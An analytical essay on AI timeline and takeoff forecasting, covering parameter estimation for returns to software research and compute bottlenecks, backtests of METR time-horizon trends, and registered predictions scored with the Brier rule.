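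The list should include adjustments the forecaster makes outside the model. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model had no revenue anchor, but its forecasters gave revenue some weight in their overall views. Extrapolating revenue from about $20 billion at 4.1-fold growth a year gave $100 trillion, most of world output, around the end of 2031. When they added revenue to the model in August, they had to remove any earlier adjustment for it. The adjustments that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe in August don't include one for revenue, so they seem to have avoided counting it twice.

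When one observation bears on several parameters, the safest method is to estimate them jointly. Suppose a forecaster considers doubling times of 4 and 5.5 months equally likely, considers thresholds of one and three years equally likely, and treats the two parameters as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%, and the average wait in the earlier table is 56 months. Then a new AI does some impressive work. The forecaster judges that this had a 60% chance of happening if doubling is fast, the threshold is low, or both, and a 15% chance otherwise.

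Bayes' theorem raises the first three combinations to 31% each and lowers the slow one to 8%. The average wait falls to 53 months. A forecaster who considers the parameters one at a time will see that the observation favours both the shorter doubling time and the lower threshold. If they then adopt both, they get 44 months, and one observation has moved the forecast by a year instead of three months. But that combination is no more likely than the one with only the shorter doubling time or the one with only the lower threshold. If a short doubling time already explains the impressive work, the work is no further reason to lower the threshold.

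The answer changes if the observation would be surprising unless both were true. If the observation has a 60% chance of occurring under the fastest combination and a 15% chance under each of the others, the probability of the fastest combination rises to 57% and the average wait falls to 51 months. In such a case, Kokotajlo's two changes would support each other.

Models like the AI Futures Project's can do this with few changes, because they already run many simulations with different parameter values. The forecaster can weight each simulation by how well it predicts a new AI's horizon, uplift and revenue, then forecast from the weighted simulations. Halstead did something similar when he reweighted his simulations to match his own distribution for the Automated Coder before forecasting later milestones. Each observation then counts once, through the weights, however many parameters it affects.

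To use the weights, a forecaster still has to assign a probability to each observation, which is hard to do for an impression they have already had. If a forecaster had written down in January 2026 what an AI with a 12-hour horizon should be able to do in a real codebase, they could have compared that with what Opus 4.6 did in February and lowered the threshold by the difference.

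## Setting takeoff parameters that past data cannot test

A forecaster could compare Opus 4.6 with what they had expected because the model existed, but takeoff parameters describe a period in which AIs do most AI research, and that period has barely begun. Kwa would have liked to test his model of research automation on data from before 2026. He wrote in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that "a backtest is likely not feasible because automation was minimal before 2025".

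Forecasters can still estimate these parameters from past research done by people, then assume that the same values will hold when AIs do the research. The estimates differ so much that some imply a takeoff that speeds up and others imply one that fades out.

### Returns to software research

The most important of these parameters is probably the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose AIs have taken over all of a company's AI research and the company adds no more chips. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

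Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write this as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. With research fully automated, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises over time if λ is larger than β, which means r = λ/β is above 1.

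The next table shows the equation's results for β = 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the current pace of gains from software alone.

| Gain in software efficiency | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 30 | 23 | 17 |
| 1,000-fold | 91 | 45 | 26 |
| 33,000-fold | 212 | 68 | 30 |
| 1 million-fold | 454 | 90 | 33 |

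At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and a million-fold gain takes 38 years. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, the same gain takes under three years, and efficiency becomes infinite after 35 months. Physical limits rule out infinite efficiency, so r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far software can improve before then.

After a year, efficiency has risen 5.3-fold in the run with r = 0.8 and 8.3-fold in the run with r = 1.2. Both figures are well within Epoch AI's 80% interval for current software progress, so an observer with measurements that imprecise couldn't tell which run they were in. By the end of the second year, the gains are 19-fold and 350-fold, which would be easy to tell apart.

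Returns above 1 also don't determine how fast progress accelerates. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after 67 months instead of 35. Chan and colleagues average Epoch AI's estimates for three fields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

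### Where the estimates of returns come from

Nobody can observe r directly, but when efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI systems' efficiency at fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an r of 1.07. The paper lists this estimate alongside several earlier ones, including three from Epoch AI's researchers.

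| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency at fixed tasks, against lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and fairly small errors in the inputs could move any of the other three central estimates across 1. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the figures for vision and language models, measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each field. If that count doubled each year while the true research effort, including people in neighbouring fields, grew 2.4-fold, an estimate of 1.2 should have been 0.95.

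Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the years these estimates cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small. Part of the measured gain from software therefore came from having more chips. In a takeoff driven by software alone, the number of chips stays fixed, so r would be lower than the historical figure. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

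The estimates also concern human researchers. Economists have checked such equations mostly against growth of a few percent a year, and a workforce that doubles every few months may run into limits that never mattered before.

### Whether compute can hold research back

The runs above leave out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a company has a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, the benefit depends on how far labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for instance through better-designed experiments, but if σ is below 1, the shortage of compute limits what extra labour can add.

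Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed. The standard formula then gives these increases in total research input:

| σ | Labour rises 100-fold | Labour rises 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.87 | 7-fold | 23-fold |
| 0 | None | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of σ from a single dataset, and they are roughly the highest and lowest values in the table. The dataset has 27 observations, one per company per year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One estimate is based on how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more compute per employee that this estimate was 2.58.

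Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In that version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and each one became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

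A runaway takeoff requires only r above 1 if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, ideas must get so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed staff of humans could start the takeoff on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions about whether AI research can produce a runaway takeoff without more chips.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. An error in the fraction would not matter if the true fraction were constant. But a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and that number is the variable of interest in the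 second version. The case for the second version rests mostly on the argument that small experiments may not show what works at large scale, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on that as unsettled.

Whether σ is above or below 1 may also matter less than it seems. The AI Futures Model's median corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which technically makes compute a bottleneck, but in the example above total research input could still rise about a hundredfold before reaching its ceiling. Kwa set σ to exactly 1 and argued that the choice hardly affects his results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models.

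### Research taste and the length of a training run

Researchers can also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. Forecasters use "research taste" to mean the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In the AI Futures Model, AIs' research taste drives much of the acceleration after the Automated Coder, and modelling that taste takes about six parameters. Two important ones are how fast an AI's taste improves and how much more progress a top researcher's taste yields than a median researcher's.

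In August 2026 the project's three forecasters estimated the rate of improvement at 3 (Kokotajlo), 2.69 (Halstead) and 2.3 (Lifland). Their estimates of the advantage of top researchers were closer, between 4 and 4.35 times. Lifland had just raised his rate from 2.1 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. So taste is starting to become measurable, though choosing a research direction for the next two years has no checkable answer.

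Another parameter is the time between an improved AI and the better one it helps to build. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs can take three months or more. After about a year in the r = 1.2 run, efficiency doubles in less than three months. From then on, the AIs in the equation benefit from discoveries that nobody has had time to train into them. Companies could shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but how far that can go is unclear.

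The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its model until August. Adding it made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead suspected that the model was missing other delays too, so in a quarter of his simulations he made takeoff last at least six months. Both numbers are guesses, but leaving them out would have meant assuming that there were no other delays.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson had to choose many of these values in 2023, when even less evidence was available. His compute-centric model treats takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. He also had to estimate how far the tasks AI can do would make up for those it can't. He based this on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, which may or may not resemble AI research.

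The length of takeoff in his model also depends heavily on how much more effective compute it takes to automate the last tasks than the first ones. He assumed a million-fold gap between 1% and 100% automation. At the 12-fold yearly growth that *Takeoff speeds update* uses, crossing that gap would take 5.6 years if AI didn't speed up research at all. A 10,000-fold gap would take 3.7 years, and a 100 million-fold gap would take 7.4. Epoch AI could measure the growth rates within a couple of years, and others used them to correct his median date for AGI, but nobody can measure the gap until AI has crossed most of it.

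### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that present-day data might answer. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. In their model it requires

(returns to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the returns at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both seemed to be tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit). The condition then holds if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

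To see how close companies are, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, though they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. On these figures the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain per point has been rising.

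This conclusion depends on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement, which would raise the returns to 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The same 9% would then mean the loop is already self-sustaining. Other plausible corrections make that less likely. If the true speed-up is twofold, the gain is only 4% per point, and engineers' time is only part of what research needs. Research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. It seems fair to conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the calculation doesn't justify much more confidence than that.

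### Roodman's test on world output

Past data can test one model of this type. In 2020 David Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, modelled world output since 10,000 BC. He used an equation like the one for software, in which growth speeds up as output rises, and added random shocks. When he fitted the model to the whole series, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047.

Roodman also tested the model sequentially, fitting it to the data up to each date, predicting the next observation, and checking where the true figure fell in the predicted range. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower in recent decades.

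Those errors came in runs, with several in a row in the same direction. The model treats each shock as independent of the last, so such runs suggest that its ranges are too narrow when the growth regime changes. Thousands of years of accelerating growth weren't enough to predict how fast the Industrial Revolution would go. A forecaster who calibrates a takeoff model on a decade of AI research by humans is in a worse position, and should probably expect errors at least as persistent.

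### Wide priors and sensitivity analysis

A forecaster who can't test a parameter can give it a wide distribution and publish how much the result depends on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does this for six inputs. In its model, software progress runs away only if efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do both increase fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

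The breakdown is more useful than the 49%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress runs away, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The growth rate of METR's time horizon accounts for almost none of the uncertainty. Replacing METR's trend since 2023 with the slower one since 2019 would lower the returns for capability from 3.45 to about 2.3, still well above the 1 required. The choice of window hardly matters here, although it moved the work-month forecast by many months.

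*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it is only the share of draws from ranges that the author chose to span the published evidence. The sensitivity analysis also can't show the effect of needing compute for experiments, because the model leaves that out. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that this need would stop any runaway growth would halve the 49%.

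### Conservative assumptions

Another option is to choose values that make the conclusion harder to reach. Besides ruling out superexponential growth and full automation, Kwa assumes that automated tasks can't make up for the ones people still do. Even so, research output in most of his simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. This argument is strong because a sceptic can't reject the result by calling those assumptions too generous. They would have to find a less cautious assumption, such as setting σ to 1, which Kwa says favours earlier dates.

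An assumption is conservative only relative to a particular claim. Slow automation is the cautious assumption for someone arguing that AI will transform research by 2035, but a fast takeoff is the cautious assumption for a government estimating how much warning it will get. Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts because the model leaves out research taste, and he offers it as a model of when automation arrives, not of what follows. A forecaster who makes several conservative choices should call the result a bound, because it is no longer a best guess.

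### DiGiovanni's imprecise ranges

Forecasters who use a wide distribution still have to choose its median, and Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that they can justify the choice. In an online exchange about the AI 2027 model, he argued that intuitions are only as good as the feedback that trained them, and nobody has had feedback on takeoffs. If a forecaster is choosing between medians of 40 and 50 and can find no reason to prefer either, DiGiovanni would keep both, along with everything in between, and report the resulting range of forecasts. He does trust his intuition that 2060 is too late for a median AGI date, because it draws on a lot of evidence about the pace of progress.

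For example, r measures the returns to software research. With a median of 1.07 and the spread in the table of estimates, r has a 56% chance of being above 1. If the median could be anything from 0.83, the figure for chess, to 1.89, the figure for language models, the same spread puts that chance anywhere from 34% to 93%. A forecaster using DiGiovanni's method would report that whole range.

Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate these parameters precisely, but he didn't think this undermined the work. He valued it for giving people a comprehensive framework for thinking about takeoff and for making the forecasters' reasoning easier to inspect. DiGiovanni replied that if Lifland's beliefs really are imprecise, publishing a single distribution could mislead people about them.

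DiGiovanni seems right that forecasters should publish a range for a parameter like r, because publishing only 56% hides the choice of fields behind it, and nobody knows how to make that choice. But the ends of the range are judgements too, and someone deciding whether to spend money on preparing for a takeoff still needs a way to act on "34% to 93%". A forecaster can give the range and then name the value they would bet on, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on that bet.

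### Markers stated in advance

A forecaster who can't test a parameter today can still say what would count as evidence later, such as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR asked a related question in a 2025 pilot study. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 8%.

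A marker must be something people can measure when its date arrives. Lifland recalled on AXRP that in the AI 2027 scenario, software progress in early 2026 is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. That claim has a number and a date, but nobody can observe the rate without AI. By August 2026 the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to read, but it can falsely suggest a takeoff. Its growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, more because of reasoning models than because AIs were doing research. Faster growth is evidence of a takeoff only if it remains after excluding one-off jumps and the effects of adding staff and chips.

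Requiring the doubling to last would screen out some false alarms but would delay detection. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the pace of progress doubles after about nine and a half months. If a forecaster waits another six months to be sure that the change is sustained, progress will already be more than five times as fast as at the start.

The threshold of 15% more research effort per index point could give an earlier warning, because companies would cross it before the pace had doubled. But outsiders can't estimate the gain per point properly without knowing how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AIs, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

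## Testing a forecast on data it was not fitted to

New time horizon measurements come out every few months, so a forecaster can test a doubling time much sooner than a takeoff parameter. Forecasters who don't want to wait can run a backtest, in which they fit a model to data up to a past date and score its predictions against later data.

### A backtest with a moving cut-off

A model may forecast well from one past date by luck, so forecasters usually repeat the test from several. They fit the model to all the data before a cut-off date, predict the next result and record the error. Then they move the cut-off forward and repeat the process.

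The next table shows the results of this test on METR's January 2026 figures. The forecast at each cut-off is an exponential through GPT-4's March 2023 version and the latest model at that point, extended to the next model's release date.

| Data up to | Doubling time | Next model | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 174 days | o3 | 74 minutes | 121 minutes | 0.72 doublings too low |
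| o3 | 149 days | GPT-5 | 204 minutes | 214 minutes | 0.07 doublings too low |
| GPT-5 | 148 days | Claude Opus 4.5 | 357 minutes | 320 minutes | 0.16 doublings too high |

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 0.43 doublings, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.3. Unlike the cross-validation described earlier, this test never uses later results to predict earlier ones. But it only covers predictions two to four months ahead, and a mistake in the doubling time causes a larger error over three years than over three months.

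### How hindsight gets in

Nobody had the table's numbers in 2025, so the table does not show what a forecaster could have predicted then. For example, METR's figure for GPT-5 in August 2025 was 138 minutes, not the 214 in the table. A strict backtest uses each figure as it stood on the cut-off date.

Hindsight also affects the choice of models. The table includes only models that turned out to be important, and it starts from one of two versions of GPT-4. Starting from the November 2023 version gives an RMSE of 0.44 instead of 0.43, so we can't tell from the backtest which start is better, even though the choice changes the doubling time up to Opus 4.5 by 35 days.

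The hardest leak to remove comes from choosing the form of the model after seeing the data. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster fits separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models, using only data from before January 2025, and finds that the lines would have predicted 2025 well. The slopes use no data from 2025, but the forecaster got the idea of using two lines from seeing that year's results. Epoch AI's comparison of eight kinds of trend, in which separate lines for reasoning models did best, has this weakness. It shows which kind of trend describes the past best, but a forecaster at the cut-off date might not have thought to use it.

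*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to prevent leaks by posing 287 questions at past dates and letting the AI forecaster search only material published by then. The AI might still have learned an answer in training, so the designers can generate new questions dated after its training data ends. This doesn't work for a human forecaster who lived through the test period, so the only complete protection in that case is to write the forecast down before the results exist.

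### Scaling laws registered in advance

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did both. They wanted to predict how well language models would do on difficult tasks from their scores on simpler ones. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 public models and found that three weighted combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. For most tasks, their formula amounts to

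accuracy = σ(b1 × S1 + b2 × S2 + b3 × S3 + a)

S1, S2 and S3 are the three combined scores, σ is the logistic function, and the regression estimates the remaining four numbers.

The formula was fitted to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested on 30 models trained with more. It predicted the stronger models' results much better than training compute did, including on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. A separate test used two agent benchmarks, which require a model to take many actions in a row. The top 10% of models were held out, and the formula fitted to the rest closely predicted GPT-4's score.

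This split separates weak models from strong ones regardless of release date, so some of the models used for fitting came out after some of those used for testing. Ruan and his co-authors also made some choices after seeing results. They used three combined scores partly because three performed best in most of their experiments, which makes the test results look better than they should. For arithmetic tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter, because the usual limit let in so many near-perfect models that prediction became trivial. That made the test harder, but they could only have made this choice after seeing the results.

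They dealt with this by publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promising to report four months later how well the formulas predicted the performance of new models. By 1 September they had 20 more models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used in the fitting. The formulas predicted performance well on the tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. On school mathematics problems with simple prompting, the predictions were "a bit off", in the paper's words, though still better than predictions based on compute.

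Ruan and colleagues also report reasonable forecasts on three harder benchmarks. These forecasts are weaker evidence because the researchers fitted new formulas after choosing which benchmarks to include and setting a compute limit for each.

The registered test is about as clean as any in this field, but it covers a narrower question than a timeline forecast does. The formula predicts a new model's other capabilities from its scores on simple benchmarks, so someone must first build the model and measure it. The formula can't predict when a model that good will arrive, which is what most people want to know about an Automated Coder.

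### Forecasts of agent benchmarks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) added release date as a predictor and compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the score. That measure is either a weighted combination of other benchmark scores or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

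They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the RMSE for the best models of each period, on a scale where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| General measure used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
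|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Combined benchmark score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, based on release date and Arena ratings, for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model has a rating. The 0.095 probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because luck partly determines which of six methods rank near the top when they are tested on a small number of leading models. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence about longer ones. Their forecasts, published in February 2025, extended 11 months ahead.

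They made two forecasts for some benchmarks because an AI's score depends heavily on the software around it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple setup and 62% with the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple setup and 87% with the best.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result reported around then |
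|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best setup | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), best setup | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research), little effort on setup | 0.73 | Above 1 |

The 81% comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The other two results come from notes that Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, published on her blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. According to her, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks on what appears to be Cybench, and the best AIs had outscored the reference solutions on RE-Bench, which score 1.

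One forecast was six points too high and another 16 points too low. RE-Bench is a less fair comparison, because its forecast assumed little effort on the setup. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best AIs to reach a score of 1 in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result came nearly a year before their central date but inside the interval, which was so wide that it would have contained almost any outcome. They had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too cautious, and that seems to have happened on two of the three benchmarks.

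Even the miss on SWE-bench Verified is hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If those tests reject every correct solution, an AI that solved everything honestly would score at most about 84%, so the benchmark's faults alone would have made the forecast of 87% too high.

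### Claude Opus 4.6 and the three doubling times

METR has checked its own trend against new models too. In August 2025 it said that GPT-5 was near the upper edge of its earlier forecasts, which is slight evidence for a faster trend. GPT-5's January 2026 figure is another 0.6 doublings higher relative to the same forecasts, although the model has not changed.

We can use Claude Opus 4.6 to test the three doubling times in METR's January 2026 table, which come from data since 2019, 2023 and 2024. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of T days predicts a horizon of 320 × 2^(73/T) minutes for Opus 4.6. METR's corrected value is 719 minutes.

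| Doubling time | Predicted horizon | How far below 719 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 414 minutes | 0.80 doublings |
| 130.8 days | 471 minutes | 0.61 doublings |
| 88.6 days | 566 minutes | 0.34 doublings |

All three trends gave predictions that were too low, and the fastest, with a doubling time of 88.6 days, came closest. The predictions differ by less than half a doubling, which is smaller than the noise in the measurements, so this test can't establish which trend is most accurate.

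Suppose each measured horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, as in the earlier calculation. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the growth between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.5, or 0.71 doublings. The result is then 1.7 times as likely under the fastest trend as under the slowest. A forecaster who started with a one-third probability on each trend would move to 42% for the fastest, 33% for the middle one and 25% for the slowest. METR tests both models on the same tasks, so the two measurements probably share some of their errors. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the probabilities become 51%, 31% and 18%, which still leaves about an even chance that one of the slower trends is right.

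The comparison also mixes two versions of the data. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes comes from before METR's March 2026 correction, and Opus 4.6's 719 minutes comes from after it. If the correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the maximum of 20%, the predictions fall to 331, 377 and 453 minutes, and every trend looks worse. Leaving out METR's public tasks makes the trends look better, because Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 431 minutes. That is closest to the slowest trend's prediction, though Opus 4.5's horizon would probably change by 5% to 10% as well. A forecaster who hadn't chosen the version in advance could pick one that supported the trend they preferred.

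Waiting would help because the predictions move apart. The fastest and slowest trends differ by twice the 0.71-doubling standard error after about 228 days, which was July 2026. By then the fastest trend predicts 32 hours and the slowest 12. The predictions are then far enough apart for a useful test, but 32 hours is far above the 16-hour limit of what METR's task suite can measure.

The second result that seems to favour fast growth, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of about 17 hours in April, isn't independent of the first if both comparisons start from Opus 4.5. An unluckily low measurement for Opus 4.5 would make growth to every later model look faster than it was. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew by half a doubling in two months, which is close to the middle trend.

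### Cotra's registered predictions

Forecasters can also register their own judgement without a formula. On 13 December 2024, Cotra did this for 2025 in a survey run by Sage, a forecasting group. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from about 2% to 24% about a week after she answered.

Her largest error, by contrast, was an underestimate. She expected the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She had multiplied the survey's figure for 2024 by the growth she expected, but a friend later told her that the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. The same growth from that figure would have given $24 billion. So more than half of the miss may have come from the starting value, which she had no reason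 to doubt, and the rest from her judgement about growth.

The survey's other respondents made similar mistakes. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, against the actual 81%, and about half the actual revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the overshoot on benchmarks gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views. Some individuals perhaps should change theirs, because people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But a forecaster can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Accurate benchmark predictions therefore don't show that someone's date for human-level AI is right.

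On 14 January 2026 Cotra published predictions for the end of that year.

| Quantity | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | About 17 hours (April) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | Not given | 167 (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | Over $105 billion without xAI (August) |

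The index score is the one Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The revenue figure is the sum of over $65 billion for Anthropic, reported by Reuters, and over $40 billion for OpenAI, reported by the Business Times. All three quantities were close to her medians with months to go, so her medians will probably prove too cautious, though the outcomes will probably fall well within her ranges where she gave them.

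Cotra, the METR forecaster who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in March 2026, may never find out how far off her time-horizon forecast was. She noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and in May METR warned that the limit for accurate measurement was even lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts was probably too cautious as well. Its median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the record had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May. The remaining 0.13 doublings would take less than four weeks even at the slowest of METR's three paces. METR had added no newer model to its tracker by August, so the forecast had not yet been shown to be too low.

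### A scoring rule that rewards honesty

A median shows whether a forecaster was too high or too low, but not whether they were too confident. Testing for overconfidence requires the forecaster to state probabilities, which can then be scored. The Brier score, used earlier to compare growth curves, uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

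The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance. The table gives their expected score for three possible answers, under the Brier score and under a rule that uses the difference between the forecast and the outcome without squaring it.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected difference without squaring |
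|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and says so, has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. Stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. If the errors were not squared, the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain, so grading forecasts that way would reward overconfidence.

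Cotra's January post included ten tasks that suit this rule. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AIs had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave about 20%. On 13 August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence (2026) with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
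| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: not done, on track | Make a film fit for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

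A correct call at these probabilities scores 0.04 and a surprise scores 0.64. If the year had ended that day, the failures on the birthday party and the video and the success on the mathematics paper would have been three surprises, and the average score would have been 0.22. If AIs manage the party and the video by December, the paper is the only surprise and the average falls to 0.10. If Cotra then decides that the paper doesn't count, the average falls to 0.04.

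AIs had proved more than a dozen open results, but readers doubted that the AIs could explain their work well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she judged the prediction "beaten in spirit". Her ruling is more believable because it worsens her own score, but a different grader could reasonably have ruled the other way.

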